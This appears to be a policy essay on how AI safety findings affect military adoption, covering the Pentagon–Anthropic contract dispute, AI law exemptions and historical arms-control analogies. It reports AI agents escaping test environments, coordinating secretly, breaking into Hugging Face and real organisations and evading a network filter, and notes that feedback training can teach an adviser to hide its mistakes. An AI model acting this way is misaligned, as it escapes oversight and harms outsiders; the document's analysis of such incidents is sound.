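One of Wei Dai's supporters worries less about false confidence than about methods that hide problems, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which can teach it to please the raters. If officers rated an AI adviser's briefings, the adviser could become more agreeable and better at concealing its mistakes, and the officers would think it had simply improved.

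Wei Dai also suggests telling leaders that there are probably important problems that neither they nor their advisers understand. A commander who accepted this would leave a margin for unknown faults even after a system had passed every test. This is sensible engineering practice, but it is hard to defend in a budget meeting when a rival appears to be catching up.

### The agents that broke out in 2026

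In the summer of 2026, leaders saw an unusually clear example of an AI safety problem. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI test escaped from their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online library where developers store and share models and data. The Hungarian newspaper Népszava reported that the agents broke their own rules because they could not solve their task otherwise. An August investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked.

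At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. According to Anadolu Agency, a malicious software package from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

These incidents show that capable agents can get past their developers' barriers and attack outsiders whom nobody told them to attack, and a leader can understand this without any theory of AI. The incidents happened in tests of hacking skill, so they don't show how often an agent doing ordinary office work would break out.

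### How the companies responded

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work. For two weeks, OpenAI paused the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training again. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had slipped past a network filter during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

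This is close to what Wei Dai's first two premises predict. The companies stopped because of a problem they understood, and made restarting depend on fixing it. But the pauses were short and partial, and OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Competition therefore limited the incidents' effect even on companies that took them seriously.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow improvements in capability when safeguards can't keep up, and to spend the time on alignment, interpretability, security and testing. According to Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026), Amodei thought one or two extra years before AI reaches what he calls "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk. He warned that within six to 12 months, without enough safeguards, AI could be able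 to direct swarms of agents that take over large parts of the internet.

In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in proposals to slow down. He later wrote that models at the time were too weak to act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, and that current systems provide far more evidence about their abilities and failures. This is a public example of safety evidence changing a leader's mind, although he runs a company founded around AI safety and was easier to persuade than most.

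The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all supported him to some degree. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman added that pacing does not mean stopping, and that development should be slower than it could be because monitoring and safety cases are costly. The article also quotes the investor Michael Burry, who called the companies' appeals self-serving because a slowdown protects the firms already in the lead. It quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, who told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could slow down by themselves if their unreleased models were really dangerous.

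### How US officials responded

Defence officials rejected a slowdown. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that on 23 September Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's top AI officer, acknowledged that any technology brings risks but said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Amodei's essay had also proposed coordination between companies and cooperation between countries, so he was not asking the United States to disarm alone. Népszava, citing Politico, reported that Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, described AI as a race that his country can't lose. Earlier in the month, the Pentagon's chief technology officer had dismissed a widely shared warning from an Anthropic researcher (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

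President Trump also refused. He argued that restrictions would help China and called opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy", MeriTalk reported. According to Népszava, he also argued that the fears are unfounded because advanced AI will stay under human control. He did sign the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, and his government agreed to a dialogue on AI with China, but neither step required anyone to slow down.

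The refusal is weak evidence of how the incidents affected officials' beliefs, because the Pentagon had refused before. In May 2023 its chief information officer, John Sherman, answered "No" to calls for a six-month pause (Demarest 2023, *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*). Amodei and the Pentagon both opposed slowing down in 2023, and by 2026 only Amodei had changed his position.

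The officials held different views. In May 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, urged great care in using AI to deliver lethal force, according to Hindustan Times' *AI vs humans in battlefield*. He said people must be confident that AI will cause violence only where they intend. In Congress, Senator Richard Blumenthal warned that an AI system that breaks into networks is as dangerous to the Pentagon as to any other organisation.

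Scrutiny increased in autumn, but leaders did not decide to slow down. In October, senators from both parties proposed a law that would require new reporting on the Pentagon's large AI contractors and provide them with voluntary guidance, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The companies kept asking for safeguards. In a 20 October letter to California's governor, OpenAI supported requiring effective shutdown controls and yearly independent audits, Broadband Breakfast reported.

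### Why the officials may have refused

One explanation is that the evidence did not persuade officials. Trump's remark about human control and the dismissal of the Anthropic researcher are both consistent with this. Officials had reasons to doubt the companies, which stood to gain from rules that hold back competitors. The Pentagon was also in court with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use. If these doubts mattered, the same findings might have been more persuasive had they come from a government laboratory.

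Some officials appear to have taken the danger seriously. In August, after the break-ins, the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). In June, the administration had interrupted the use of models it considered dangerous by imposing export controls that forced Anthropic to cut off access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its two strongest models. It lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho. In August it told the leading developers that it would review new models for their potential to help make biological weapons or break into classified systems. These measures all concern what a model could do in the wrong hands, so officials may have believed the evidence about dangerous capability more readily than the evidence about loss of control.

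Another explanation is that officials accept the danger but consider losing to China worse. CIA director John Ratcliffe said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach because none exists, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*. When more than 1,300 AI workers called for slower development, people inside the administration replied by asking about China, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). They feared losing a lead they put at roughly six months. In the adoption rule from earlier, such officials estimate the risk realistically but still judge that restraint would do more harm. More proof that agents can escape would change their decision only if it greatly raised the estimated risk.

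The evidence may also have made AI look more valuable as a weapon. A general may see an agent that escapes a sealed environment and breaks into a well-defended company as a very good hacker. The National Security Agency (NSA) was testing Anthropic's Mythos on American military networks and looking for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*. A former senior official said that giving up Mythos would amount to "unilateral disarmament", the phrase Stanley later used about a slowdown. US Central Command had also used Claude in Operation Epic Fury. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) took this use as proof that AI is now central to American warfighting.

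The timing weakens this explanation in the case of the July incidents. Ratcliffe compared frontier models to "digital nuclear weapons" on 30 June, almost two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, as The Straits Times reported in *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*. Officials already knew that the models were powerful, so the break-ins could at most have strengthened that belief.

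Public statements best fit the view that competition outweighed the danger, because Stanley and Ratcliffe both mentioned the risks before dismissing delay. This is weak evidence, because an official who privately thinks the danger is imaginary has good reason to acknowledge it in public anyway, and one who wants a new cyberweapon has good reason not to say so.

### What evidence would settle it

Each explanation predicts different behaviour out of public view.

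| If officials | Their confidential estimates of losing control would be | After the July break-in they would | A verified Chinese slowdown would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt the danger | Very low | Change little | Give them little reason to slow down |
| Accept the danger but fear China more | Substantial | Add safeguards that cause little delay | Make them much more willing to slow down |
| See a better weapon | High or low | Seek more money and freedom for hacking agents | Tempt them to extend their lead |

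Budget requests and the permissions that commands give their agents would be better evidence than speeches, especially if investigators could compare the months before and after July. The NSA's use of Mythos is inconclusive, because the agency also had a defensive reason for wanting it. In mid-July the Air Force told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, then withdrew the demand within a month. The Hindustan Times reported that the new guidance could still change with the outcome of the court case, so the withdrawal is not clear evidence of a new appreciation of Anthropic's models.

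Staffing offers a simpler test. In 2023, the Pentagon office that teaches project teams about responsible AI was allowed to hire ten people. Only three of those posts were filled in February 2026, and the GAO thought the department was unlikely to fill the rest. Filling them would cost almost nothing compared with the Pentagon's spending on AI, and would not delay any weapon by much. If the posts stay empty after a summer of break-ins, fear of China is a poor explanation, and it becomes more likely that officials do not take the danger seriously.

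How officials react to safety findings affects what researchers should do. Officials who doubt the results need independent confirmation, for example from government scientists who repeat the companies' experiments on classified networks. Officials who believe the results but fear China need safeguards that cause less delay, or a way to check what China is doing. For officials who see the AI as a potential weapon, another demonstration of how cleverly an agent escapes could make matters worse. Researchers might do better to measure how often agents attack targets outside their orders, because even a commander who wants a hacking agent has reason to reject one that might break into a Chinese network without permission.

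## Whether contracts, laws and company refusals reach military use

An official who doubts a safety finding may still have to act on it under a contract or a law. Findings become rules in stages. Suppose a company's tests show that its model often names the wrong person when it searches surveillance footage. The company can forbid that use in its own policy, then write the policy into its contracts, which bind its customers. Later, a legislature can require every developer to run such tests and publish the results, or it can ban the use. For military customers the process usually ends with the contract, because lawmakers have left the armed forces out of the main AI laws.

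### Where AI laws stop

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. According to the Act's preamble, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes must comply, and so must a military system later used for policing. A company that offers the same system to hospitals and armies must therefore meet the requirements for hospitals, but the army's own use remains exempt.

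The Act also regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since August 2025, companies that put the largest of these on the European market have had to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. An army that runs the same weights benefits from this work, but it does not have to report its own incidents.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence completely. States also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions.

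California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes large developers' safety commitments enforceable. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. They must also report critical safety incidents. But the statute's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, and companies may remove details from their published documents to protect national security. A developer that supplies the Pentagon must still describe how it tests its models for catastrophic risks, but it need not assess the risks of using those models in lawful military operations.

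New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also places its duties on developers. States cannot regulate the operations of the federal government, under a doctrine that goes back to the Supreme Court's 1819 decision in *McCulloch v. Maryland*. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois can therefore affect a military model only through the company that makes it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker still. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Gan's model of the race implies that it will not slow the companies down. Its announced terms cover how the companies manage themselves and place no duty on the armed forces. An auditor might find a fault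 in a model before the Pentagon receives it, but would have no right to inspect the model on a classified network.

When a contract permits "any lawful use", the remaining limits on military AI are the Constitution, surveillance statutes and the law of war, none of which was written with language models in mind. No American statute bans fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive on them requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department can change that directive itself.

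### Two limits in a contract

Anthropic tried to fill these gaps by contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the company asked for. Since March 2025, the department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. The product's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

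In autumn 2025, during talks with Anthropic about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department demanded the right to use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions. The Hindustan Times, citing the New York Times, reported that the company cut 25 pages of restrictions to those two.

Amodei defended the limits partly with safety findings. He wrote to Emil Michael, the undersecretary in charge of research, that the limits came from the company's understanding of "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake would be grave. On surveillance, it argued that AI enables practices that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies have bought records of people's movements from data brokers, and a model could combine millions of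 these records into profiles that no team of analysts would have time to compile.

The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it and could not observe how the department used the model. Commercial Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect a harmful request. Claude Gov had only a monitor that gave each request a risk score, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Anthropic would probably have learned of a violation only from a whistleblower or a newspaper.

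NDTV Profit's *'Can't Use AI To Defend From Missile Attack'* describes a podcast interview in which Michael gave the department's side. He compared AI to aircraft, whose makers do not tell the armed forces where to fly. He also said that when he asked about a hypersonic missile two minutes from its target, Anthropic in effect told him to call when it happened. In court, he said this complaint came from a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic offered to consider exceptions to its limits in real time. He was right that nobody can negotiate an exception in two minutes, but a standing exception for missile defence would have met his objection without giving up the general rule.

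### The ban and the first court decisions

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to the court, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that none of the department's many other vendors had raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or perhaps treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

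Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth added that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon later narrowed this ban to work on defence contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

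On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, but talks continued. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March, one in California and one in Washington, because Hegseth had relied on two different statutes. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of AI technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

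### Removal orders and an exception for Mythos

The ban spread down the supply chain. In April the drone maker General Atomics told its suppliers to review their orders and comply (*GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic*, 2026). Breaking Defense explained that this was hard because software companies use one another's products, so a customer may not know that an application relies on Claude. The department's own deadline moved from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September.

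The Air Force set an earlier deadline. On 9 July its research laboratory told contractors to find all their uses of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. In mid-July it sent a similar demand, covering software for weapons and control systems, to several of the largest defence companies. It withdrew that demand about a month later.

The NSA, which belongs to the same department, continued its tests of Mythos. *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude* (Poulson, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen staff inside the agency to guide its use and customise models. Anthropic could therefore see more of this work than it had ever seen of the work done with Claude Gov, which it supplied under an ordinary contract. It gained this access because the agency wanted Mythos enough to work around its department's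 ban.

### Two rulings on the same facts

The two courts reached opposite results, largely because the statutes differ.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute behind the designation | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile motive needed | Yes | No |
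| Why the department acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on most claims | Anthropic lost, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process. To argue that Anthropic was a security threat, the government relied on a claim in a four-page memorandum that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic cannot change a model or shut it down once the department has it. This lack of control had made Anthropic's limits unenforceable, but it also helped to disprove the government's claim. Lin also stressed that the department may choose any vendor it likes.

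The appeals court was more troubled by what Anthropic does before it delivers Claude. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition of a risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared the company would design Claude to refuse work that the contract allowed. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, mentions evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The California court had considered a similar case and found it harmless. In that case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

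The Washington ruling matters to safety researchers because it covers training as well as contract terms. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the court thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even though the company cannot alter the model afterwards. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) adds that the department may be able to use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A supplier now risks exclusion if its safety training leads a model to refuse military work. Training that makes a model more accurate or more honest about its mistakes carries much less risk.

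In October, the department told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Its statement did not mention the NSA's tests, which may have ended or continued as an exception. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged them to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still undecided on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. Unless the court has acted since, as of December 2026 the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from defence work, but the California injunction still blocks the wider ban.

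### What the refusal achieved

Other companies took the work. xAI had already agreed in February to allow all lawful uses of Grok on classified systems. OpenAI signed on the day of the ban, according to NDTV's *In Setback For Anthropic, US Court Refuses To Overturn Pentagon Ban*, and Google and Microsoft signed agreements for classified networks in May. Some of the demand went to start-ups. The head of EdgeRunner AI told The American Bazaar that a Space Force contract he had awaited for more than a year came through within weeks of the break with Anthropic.

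The refusal did not immediately end military use of Claude either. eWeek's *Anthropic Blacklisted, OpenAI Welcomed* reported that American forces used it during air strikes on Iran hours after Trump's order. Some military users did not want to lose Claude, telling the Air Force Times that they considered it better than the alternatives, and some were slow to comply. The model's quality therefore gave Anthropic enough leverage to delay Claude's replacement by some months, but not to preserve the company's terms.

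Anthropic's example may have influenced OpenAI's contract. More than 300 Google employees and 60 OpenAI employees had signed an open letter asking their companies to insist on the same limits. OpenAI's Sam Altman then said that his company's agreement contained Anthropic's two limits and a third, against AI-powered social credit systems. Government officials said that the agreement allowed all lawful purposes. Both statements could be true if the contract only repeats what the law already forbids, in which case OpenAI's limits would add little. If the limits go further than the law, the department accepted terms from OpenAI similar to those it had punished Anthropic for demanding.

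No public evidence shows that the dispute changed what the department does with AI. Scripps News' *Trump directs all government agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI tools* reports that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and called the suggestion that the department wanted it or autonomous weapons "fake". If that is true, the limits would not have stopped anything officials planned at the time, and the dispute was over who may decide in future. If officials did plan such uses, they could turn to another supplier.

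Refusals are much more likely to leave a military buyer without a supplier if companies act together. Suppose four companies can each do the job and each has a 70% chance of refusing a dangerous use. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the buyer usually finds a willing seller. If they all follow a common standard, the chance stays close to 70%. That standard could be a shared technical finding, such as that no current model meets a stated error rate for choosing human targets. However, competition law could make it risky for companies to agree on whom to supply, and a government with its own model could proceed despite their refusal.

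Supporters of the ban question whether suppliers should have such power. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. Elected leaders are also more accountable to voters than a chief executive is. These are reasons to buy from another supplier, which Lin's ruling allows, but they do not justify cutting a company off from customers who have nothing to do with the armed forces.

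Anthropic survived the dispute, although it says it lost billions of dollars in business, a figure no court has confirmed. On 19 November it listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). A company with enough civilian customers can afford to refuse the Pentagon, but a start-up that depends on military contracts probably can't.

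Neither of Anthropic's limits dealt with the risk of losing control of advanced AI. A ban on fully autonomous weapons keeps a human in charge of some lethal decisions, which helps if a model makes mistakes. But the terms would have allowed the department to give Claude agents wide access to military networks or use them in offensive cyber operations, where an agent that exceeds its orders could do great damage. Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and weapons under pressure from its largest government customer, but in the week of the ultimatum it loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the internal rules meant to strengthen its safeguards as its models become more powerful, and cited competition as a reason. The dispute is good evidence about what a supplier can achieve by refusing certain uses, but it doesn't show whether a company would withhold a model because the model might escape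 control.

### Biology's rules and a secret weapons programme

Biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering while the Soviet Union was expanding a secret biological weapons programme. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume.

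They matched the precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments required stronger physical barriers and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In 1976, within 18 months of these recommendations, the US National Institutes of Health turned them into guidelines that researchers had to follow to receive its grants.

The organisers deliberately left biological warfare off the agenda, as the historian Susan Wright recounts in *Molecular Politics* (1994). One of them, David Baltimore, told the participants at the start that they would set aside weapons and the genetic alteration of humans and concentrate on the hazards of the research. This helped them reach agreement in four days, but it meant that their rules covered only accidents, not deliberate attempts to make a germ more dangerous.

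Diplomats had dealt with biological weapons separately. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, bans their development, production and stockpiling but provides for no inspections. The United States had already given up its offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then enlarged its own programme.

Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas reconstruct that programme in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist, helped persuade Soviet leaders in the early 1970s that genetic engineering had military value. The government created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to be civilian and made some real medical products. Its scientists secretly developed weapons for the defence ministry, including antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The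 programme, including the army's own laboratories, employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned of its scale only after one of Biopreparat's directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

Asilomar did nothing to restrain this work. Soviet biologists attended the conference and read Western journals, so the open research that the guidelines made acceptable may have helped Biopreparat. But they could have read the same journals without the guidelines, and the Soviet Union had decided to expand its programme before the conference.

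In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention but couldn't prove it, and some Western scientists, including Matthew Meselson of Harvard, found the official explanation plausible. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson then led a team to the city, and in 1994 the team showed in *Science* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Animals had died along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

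The cause was probably mundane. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he had heard from others that workers removed a clogged filter and failed to replace it. If he was right, the laboratory already had the safety method it needed but carelessly failed to use it. Secrecy made the consequences worse, because local doctors did not know at first what they were treating. It also protected the programme for 13 years from outsiders who might have demanded changes.

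The comparison with AI is strongest for the rules. Asilomar's organisers set weapons aside to reach agreement on research, and European lawmakers excluded defence from the AI Act. In both cases, a military programme could continue unaffected while the civilian rules worked as intended. The weakened bacteria also resemble a commercial model trained to refuse harmful requests. Both protect against accidents and casual misuse, but a weapons laboratory can choose another strain, as the Pentagon chose another model.

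The comparison fails on supply. Biopreparat grew its own bacteria and bought nothing that had Asilomar's precautions built in. The Pentagon buys its frontier models, so it receives much of the companies' safety training whether or not a law requires it. American secrecy is also less complete. A court published the emails between Amodei and Michael within months, while the truth about Sverdlovsk took more than a decade to emerge. A state that trained its own models in secret would be much closer to Biopreparat, except that the Soviet Union had to hide its programme because it had signed a treaty against it, and no treaty forbids a state to build advanced military AI.

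## Whether technical cooperation between rivals limits their competition

The Soviet Union could break the Biological Weapons Convention in secret because nobody had the right to inspect its laboratories. A treaty to limit military AI would face the same problem. Some researchers and diplomats therefore want rivals to begin with something easier, such as comparing how they test their models. They hope cooperation on small technical matters will later extend to the weapons themselves.

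### Functionalism and spillover

The hope that technical cooperation will limit rivalry between states goes back to David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political scientist. In *A Working Peace System* (1943), he argued that states would share control of particular tasks that none of them could do well alone, even though they would not surrender their sovereignty to a world government. They already shared control of the post and the telegraph. Mitrany wanted an international agency for each such task, with only the powers that the task required. As people came to depend on these agencies, he expected cooperation to spread and war to become less attractive. Political scientists call this theory functionalism.

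In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), Ernst Haas studied six countries that had put their coal and steel industries under a common authority in 1952. He argued that cooperation in one sector creates pressure for cooperation in others, which he called spillover. For example, a common market in coal works badly if each country's railways charge more to carry foreign coal, so governments had a reason to agree on freight rates too. Businesses and trade unions that benefited from the common authority could also lobby to extend it. In 1957 the six countries agreed to create a common market for goods in general.

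Spillover happens only if groups inside each country gain from the first step and push for the next. For AI, the first step might be for American and Chinese laboratories to use the same test of whether an agent escapes from a closed environment. They would then need a common definition of an escape, and might later want to tell each other about real ones. European companies lobbied for further cooperation, but few businesses would do so for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so they would gain little from common rules.

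Stanley Hoffmann, a Harvard political scientist, made the classic objection in *Obstinate or Obsolete?* (1966). He separated economic matters from high politics, which covers a country's security, survival and standing in the world. A government that loses from one trade agreement can hope to gain from the next, but a single loss in security may be irreversible, so governments prefer to rely on themselves there even when cooperation looks better on average. This resembles Christiano's distinction between low-stakes and high-stakes settings.

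European history supports Hoffmann. In 1954 the French parliament rejected a treaty to create a common European army, while the coal and steel authority carried on. All six member countries later adopted the same currency, but each still has its own army.

Enemies have nevertheless agreed to limit weapons, which is consistent with Hoffmann's objection. His objection implies that they do so because they fear a war or a ruinous arms race, not because their scientists have become used to working together.

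### Linking one issue to another

Governments can also connect issues on purpose. In issue linkage, a government makes progress on one matter a condition for progress on another.

Linking two proposals can make an agreement possible when each would fail alone. Suppose that a duty to report AI accidents would benefit the United States by 2 units and harm China by 1, while looser controls on chip exports would benefit China by 3 and harm the United States by 1. China would refuse the first proposal and the United States would refuse the second, but accepting both would leave the United States 1 unit better off and China 2.

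But linking an agreement to other disputes can wreck it even when both sides want it. In 1974 Congress refused the Soviet Union normal trade terms unless it let people emigrate, and Moscow cancelled the trade deal. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and the Senate never approved it.

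Safety researchers and diplomats may want different things from joint research. The research is more likely to survive a crisis if nobody has tied it to other disputes, but a diplomat who wants to use it to obtain concessions has to tie it to one of them.

### What seismology did for the test bans

Nuclear testing is a good case for checking these theories because scientists from both sides studied how to detect cheating before their governments agreed on any limits.

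Underground explosions and earthquakes both shake the ground, so seismologists have to identify a tremor's cause as well as detect it. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, while an earthquake is a slip along a fault. For the same strength of waves through the Earth's interior, an earthquake usually produces stronger waves along the surface. This comparison is less reliable for small events, because their surface waves are hard to measure.

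In the summer of 1958 Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva and agreed on a design for a worldwide network of about 180 control posts, which they thought could police a ban on all but the smallest tests. But American underground tests that October suggested that explosions produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, so more earthquakes would look like possible tests. In 1959 Albert Latter and his colleagues at RAND calculated that exploding a bomb in a huge underground cavity might weaken its signals by a factor of about 300. An experiment in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966 found a factor of about 70. The research at first made a complete ban harder to agree on, because it showed how a state might cheat.

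Inspectors could have visited the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven such visits a year, but Soviet leaders, who feared that inspectors would spy, would accept no more than three. Better instruments could reduce the number of suspicious tremors, but each government would still have to decide how many foreign inspectors to accept.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect cheating with its own equipment. The treaty did not cover underground tests. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but not the competition. Kennedy promised his military chiefs an active programme of underground tests, and the United States and the Soviet Union each conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

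Seismologists later settled a dispute over a different limit. In 1974 the two powers agreed not to test weapons above 150 kilotons underground. To check this, analysts convert a tremor's magnitude, m, into the explosive yield in kilotons, Y, with a formula of the form

m = a + b log₁₀Y.

The constant a depends on the local rock. Rock beneath the American test site in Nevada weakens seismic waves more than rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so the same bomb registers about 0.4 magnitude units higher in Kazakhstan. With b at about 0.75, an analyst who ignored the difference would overestimate the yield of a Soviet test by a factor of 10^(0.4/0.75), or about 3.4. A legal 150-kiloton test would look like one of about 500 kilotons. The US government corrected for only part of this difference, and in the 1980s it accused Moscow of probable violations.

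In 1986 American seismologists set up instruments near the Soviet site under an agreement between a private environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Two years later, official teams from each country measured an explosion at the other's site. Both governments then approved detailed rules for checking yields, and the treaty came into force in 1990. This is the best evidence from the history of testing that joint technical work can remove an obstacle to arms control. However, Mikhail Gorbachev had already paused Soviet tests and wanted better relations. Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that contacts between scientists helped bring about such changes in Soviet policy, so scientific cooperation and Soviet policy may have influenced each other.

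Small nuclear tests are now much easier to detect. A worldwide monitoring system detected North Korea's first test in 2006, which had a yield below one kiloton. Countries built that system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, but the treaty has never come into force, and the US Senate voted it down in 1999. Better seismology could address the opposing senators' doubt that inspectors could catch every small test, but not their desire to keep the option of testing.

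### When rivals share safety technology

Rivals have sometimes helped each other make weapons safer. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied when they do so. A state has a good reason to help, because a rival's accident could look like an attack. But it may refuse because the rival might deploy its weapons more freely once they are safer, or learn something about how the helper's own weapons work.

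Ding explains this by the complexity of the technology. A state can share a simple safety idea without revealing much, but a complex system also requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that engineers learn by working together and can't fully write down. Sharing that knowledge takes long contact and a good deal of trust between the two countries' scientists.

The American record includes successes and failures:

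| Recipient | What the United States shared | What limited or helped the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | The general idea of coded locks on nuclear weapons | Soviet engineers could develop the idea themselves |
| Russia, from the 1990s | Equipment and methods for guarding and counting nuclear material | Weapons scientists on both sides visited and worked with each other |
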